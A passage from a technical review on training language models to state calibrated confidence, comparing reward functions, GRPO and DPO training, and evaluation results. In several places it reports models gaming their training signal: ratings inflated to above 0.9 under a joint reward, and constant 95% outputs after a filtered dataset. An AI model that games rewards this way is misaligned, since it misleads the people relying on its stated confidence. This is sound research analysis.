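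The selection of cases limits this conclusion. When the researchers repeated the search on questions where the correct answer had raised the rating, none of the top ten components matched those from the first search. These models evidently have other components that can respond to a correct answer.

Weakening the ten most important components greatly improved calibration. On one set of questions, the Llama model's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020. But the paper doesn't report AUROC, and the resulting Brier score was 0.161. If the model answered a fifth of the questions correctly, a constant rating of 0.2 would have achieved about the same ECE and Brier score. A milder intervention gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a lower Brier score (0.146), so the stronger one may have erased useful differences between ratings. Platt scaling, a standard way to rescale ratings using labelled examples, reached an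 ECE of 0.008 on half of the same data without changing the network. The intervention is therefore better evidence about where high ratings come from than about how to find false statements.

### How post-training can reward confidence

Developers often train assistants on people's choices between two replies. A person who can't check the facts may prefer the reply that sounds sure, and training will then make confident wording more likely whether or not the claims are true. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on human preferences worsened stated overconfidence, and in which assistants were often more overconfident than the pre-trained models behind them. Their own experiments included only post-trained models, so they can't confirm this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six base and post-trained models, and the comparison also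 suggests that post-training increases overconfidence. However, it measured the probabilities of answer letters, not stated ratings, and it doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible.

Training for accuracy can also inflate ratings, and here there is direct evidence from long texts. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to break its response into atomic claims and give each a confidence p between 0 and 1. In one version, they tried to improve accuracy and calibration together with the reward

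r = Σ [z + (1 − (z − p)²) − ε]

where z is 1 if an automatic checker finds support for the claim and 0 otherwise, and ε is a fixed cost per claim that discourages padding. The squared term is the Brier penalty, so honest ratings should pay. Yet about 95% of the ratings ended up above 0.9, and the AUROC was only about 0.61 to 0.62.

Liu and Wang give two reasons. First, as the model improves, more of its claims are true, so high ratings are right more often. Second, the reward covers a whole response, and responses differ mainly in how many of their claims are true, so the effect of the ratings on the reward is easily lost. The model gains 0.56 points by lowering its rating of a false claim from 0.9 to 0.5, but 1.8 points by replacing the false claim with a true one and leaving the rating at 0.9.

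### A reward that favours honest ratings

LoVeC, the system that Zhang and colleagues trained to add a rating to each sentence of a long text, uses a logarithmic reward. For a sentence that is either true or false, the reward before rescaling is

log c if the sentence is true, and log(1 − c) if it is false

where c is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the sentence has a probability q of being true. The expected reward is then

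q log c + (1 − q) log(1 − c)

Its slope with respect to c is q/c − (1 − q)/(1 − c), which is zero only when c equals q. The model earns most, on average, by stating the actual probability, so this is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. With natural logarithms, the expected rewards for two sentences and two ratings are:

| Chance that the sentence is true | Rating of 0.9 | Rating of 0.5 |
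|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.33 | −0.69 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −0.69 |

A model that always answers 0.9 loses more on the second sentence than it gains on the first. Always answering 0.5 avoids that loss but gives up the reward available on the first.

Not every plausible reward has this property. A linear reward, 1 minus the distance between the rating and the truth label, encourages exaggeration. For a sentence with a 0.9 chance of being true, it pays 0.82 on average for a rating of 0.9 and 0.90 for a rating of 1. Zhang and colleagues compared three rewards on long answers from WildHallucinations:

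| Reward | Brier score | ECE-M | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.570 |
| Quadratic | 0.070 | 0.087 | 0.551 |
| Linear | 0.085 | 0.108 | 0.543 |

The logarithmic reward probably did better because it penalizes confident errors much more severely. The quadratic penalty for a false sentence can't exceed 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty is 2.3 at a rating of 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. Both rewards are proper, since the quadratic one is the Brier score with the sign reversed, so being proper can't explain the difference. The rank correlations differ little, so the choice of reward mainly affected calibration.

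The system departs from the textbook rule in two ways. First, the truth labels are grades from 0 to 10, so the best rating is the expected grade, and the model learns to predict how much of a sentence is correct. Second, the published code raises the rescaled reward to the power of 1.5, which makes it slightly improper. If a sentence has a 0.9 chance of being entirely true and is otherwise entirely false, the rating with the highest expected reward is about 0.92, though the best whole-number answer on the 0-to-10 scale is still 9.

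### Two ways to train the ratings

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It, two small open models from 2024, on 80% of the subjects in WildHallucinations. They tested the models on another 10% of those subjects, on biographies, and on long answers about PopQA subjects. Before any reinforcement learning, both models learned the format by imitating texts that carried GPT-4o's grades as ratings. The researchers then compared two methods, adjusting less than 1% of each model's parameters.

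GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) rewards the model for texts it has just written. For each prompt, the model writes a group of texts with ratings, a checker grades every sentence, and the logarithmic formula gives each text a reward r. Training then makes a text more or less likely according to its advantage over the group:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

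The checker has to grade a huge number of sentences during training. GPT-4o would have been too expensive for this, so the researchers used a frozen copy of the original model and gave it evidence.

DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of texts prepared in advance. The original model writes a text, and GPT-4o grades each sentence against search results. The preferred version uses GPT-4o's grades as the sentences' ratings, while the rejected version has the same sentences with random wrong ratings. Training makes the preferred version more likely relative to the rejected one. This method doesn't use the logarithmic reward, and it treats all wrong ratings alike, whether the rejected version rates a sentence graded 9 as an 8 or a 0.

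As a control, the researchers gave another copy of each model a second round of imitation, using only texts with GPT-4o's grades. These are the results for Llama-3-8B when each model rated the sentences of a fixed text in turn. The first three columns are for WildHallucinations, and the last two give the rank correlation on the other datasets:

| Method | Brier score | ECE-M | Rank correlation | Biographies | PopQA |
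|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, rating in turn | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.091 | 0.012 | 0.049 |
| No training, prompted with the paragraph | 0.203 | 0.221 | 0.134 | 0.108 | 0.183 |
| Best sampling method (LUQ) | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.568 | 0.638 | 0.625 |
| Imitation only | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.511 | 0.560 | 0.527 |
| GRPO | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.570 | 0.647 | 0.628 |
| DPO | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.604 | 0.656 | 0.631 |

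Training turned a nearly useless rating into one that ranks sentences as well as a method that needs many extra samples does. Imitation produced most of this improvement, raising the correlation from about 0.1 to 0.51. GRPO and DPO added at most another 0.09 and also reduced the calibration error considerably. Gemma's prompted rating, by contrast, already had a correlation of 0.35 on WildHallucinations. Imitation hardly changed that, but GRPO and DPO raised it to 0.52.

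The calibration figures overstate the advantage over sampling, because nobody had fitted the sampling scores to labelled sentences. A simple rescaling might have closed much of the gap. The rank correlations are a fairer comparison, and by that measure the methods are close. They still complement each other, since averaging the DPO model's ratings with the sampling score raised the correlation on Llama's biographies to 0.73.

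Reinforcement learning also seems to teach the model that the ratings are ordered. Zhang and colleagues looked at the most probable ratings for a true sentence about King's College, Cambridge. After GRPO, the ratings from most to least probable were 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 0. After imitation alone, 10 came first, but 0 and 1 came next. A model that has only copied ratings can treat them as unrelated words. However, the paper shows this for just two sentences.

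These gains help to show whether a poor rating reflects missing knowledge. The test subjects were not in the training data, so training can't have taught the models many facts about them, and the models must have made better use of information they already had. But that information need not be about their own knowledge. A model could learn from the training grades that exact dates in texts about obscure companies are often wrong, and any other model could learn the same. Testing whether the ratings predict the model's own errors better than another model's, as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(IK), would help to distinguish self-knowledge from general patterns like this.

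### Reasoning about each claim

Liu and Wang trained their system, CURE, for accuracy and calibration in separate stages because they had found that a joint reward inflated its confidence ratings. CURE first reasons about the question and its own uncertainty, then lists atomic claims with a confidence rating for each, and finally writes a text from the claims that pass a threshold.

After learning the format by imitation, the model goes through three more training stages. The first uses GRPO to reward claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to the reasoning. The second uses DPO to train the ratings on pairs with the same claims. In the preferred version of each pair, a larger model has rewritten the doubts and ratings to fit the checker's verdicts, with ratings above 0.8 for supported claims, around 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. The third uses GRPO to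 reward accurate claims but excludes the tokens that express confidence from the update, so it gives the model no direct incentive to raise its ratings.

| Stage | FactBench: AUROC | LongFact: AUROC | Biographies: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, token probability | 0.541 | 0.591 | 0.691 |
| Imitation | 0.563 | 0.655 | 0.620 |
| Well-formed claims | 0.605 | 0.598 | 0.618 |
| Ratings | 0.648 | 0.656 | 0.688 |
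| Accuracy | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.676 |

On LongFact and on FactBench (a set of requests that people have made to chatbots), the finished system separated true claims from false ones better than the original model's token probabilities did. It did slightly worse on biographies. Each model judged its own claims, and the trained model's claims were more accurate (66% true on biographies, up from 46%), so the rows don't compare ratings of the same text.

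The AUROC is still modest, and the ratings are not well calibrated. On FactBench, where 84% of the claims were true, the Brier score was 0.195. A constant rating of 0.84 would have done better, at 0.13. On biographies, the score was 0.268, and the best constant rating would have scored 0.22. The system was more successful at writing fewer false claims.

### A failed attempt and its repair

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply the confidence that would otherwise take ten samples to estimate. The experiment was pre-registered, so its plan and criteria for success were public before the results came in. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The training target for its confidence on a question rose in steps from 5% if none of the ten answers was correct to 95% if all of them were. To avoid teaching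 the model false answers, the plan restricted training to the 1,107 questions for which the model's most common answer was correct.

The attempt failed. The AUROC of the stated ratings fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and accuracy from 57% to 50%. The filter had removed almost all the low-confidence examples, so the model could do well in training by writing 95% every time.

In an unplanned follow-up, training on all 2,000 questions raised the AUROC to 0.77. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled ratings stayed at 0.50, so the improvement came from the ratings and not from practice with the format. The trained model almost always wrote 5% or 95%, which made its ratings more like a yes-or-no judgment than a graded scale. Of the answers it rated 95%, 77% were correct, and of those it rated 5%, 22% were. Accuracy again fell to about 50%.

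The title is slightly misleading, because the targets count how many samples were correct, which requires an answer key, rather than how many agreed with one another. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question ten times, agreement is perfect but the target is 5%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can learn useful ratings from agreement alone.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, used the same kind of target for school maths problems but trained the model only on the rating tokens. The AUROC of Llama-3.2-3B's ratings rose from 0.51 to 0.81 with no loss of accuracy. The model also began to write longer solutions when its confidence was low, and about 20% of its solutions included a check of its own work, up from under 1.5%. Training the rating had changed the reasoning before it, which may have contributed to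 the higher AUROC.

### Do trained ratings hold up on new material?

Several of these studies tested the trained model on a task it had not seen in training. All the results in this table are for short answers:

| Model | Task | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | School maths (trained) | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| | Competition maths (new) | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| | Science exam (new) | 0.54 | 0.73 |
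| Qwen2.5-1.5B | School maths (trained) | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| | Competition maths (new) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| | Science exam (new) | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Trivia (trained) | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| | Multiple-choice exam (new) | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The rows for Llama and Qwen come from Jang and colleagues, and those for Gemma come from the repaired distillation experiment. The gain was smaller on every new task than on the training task, and in one case it disappeared.

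LoVeC did better on new long texts. Both trained versions of Llama ranked sentences from biographies and PopQA answers at least as well as those from WildHallucinations. But the form of the task hardly changed, since each text is about a named person, place or thing. Calibration transferred less well than ranking. With GRPO, Llama's ECE-M rose from 0.025 on WildHallucinations to 0.062 on PopQA, and Gemma's rose from 0.056 to 0.181.

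Zhang and colleagues also tested their models on short trivia answers. The DPO model reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the untrained model's stated ratings. Rewarding Doubt, a similar method that used 174,000 training examples from the trivia dataset itself, reached 0.86. Training on encyclopaedic paragraphs may therefore not be enough for a developer who wants ratings for legal summaries or code explanations.

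### Learning the checker's mistakes

A proper scoring rule rewards the model for predicting the checker's verdict, which can be wrong. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects a share a of true claims and wrongly accepts a share b of false ones. For a claim with a probability q of being true, the rating that earns the most is

c = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

If the checker rejects 20% of true claims because it finds no source for them and accepts 5% of false ones, the rating that scores best in training for a claim with a 0.9 chance of being true is 0.725. If these error rates are the same for all claims, the ratings still put claims in the right order, and rescaling can correct their values. But the rates probably differ, because true claims about obscure people are harder to document. A model trained this way may learn to rate those claims too low.

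If the same checker labels both the training and test data, the test can't show whether a model has learned the checker's habits. Liu and Wang used the automatic checker VeriScore for both sets of labels, so learning its habits would raise a model's score. LoVeC's DPO version has the same problem, because GPT-4o graded the sentences in both training and testing.

The GRPO version is a partial exception. It also started by imitating GPT-4o's grades, but a copy of Llama supplied the grades during GRPO itself. ECE-M, measured against GPT-4o's test grades, still fell from 0.152 to 0.025 during that stage, so this part of the improvement did not come from further training on GPT-4o's grades. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the DPO training with Llama's grades. The rank correlation fell only from 0.604 to 0.580, but ECE-M rose from 0.050 to 0.098. This could happen if the two checkers ranked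 the sentences similarly but one graded more strictly than the other.

When the checker is a copy of the model, it may also fall back on what it learned in pre-training if the search results don't settle a question. If it has learned the false claim that Marie Curie discovered radioactivity, it may grade that sentence 10, and training will then reward the model for high confidence in it.
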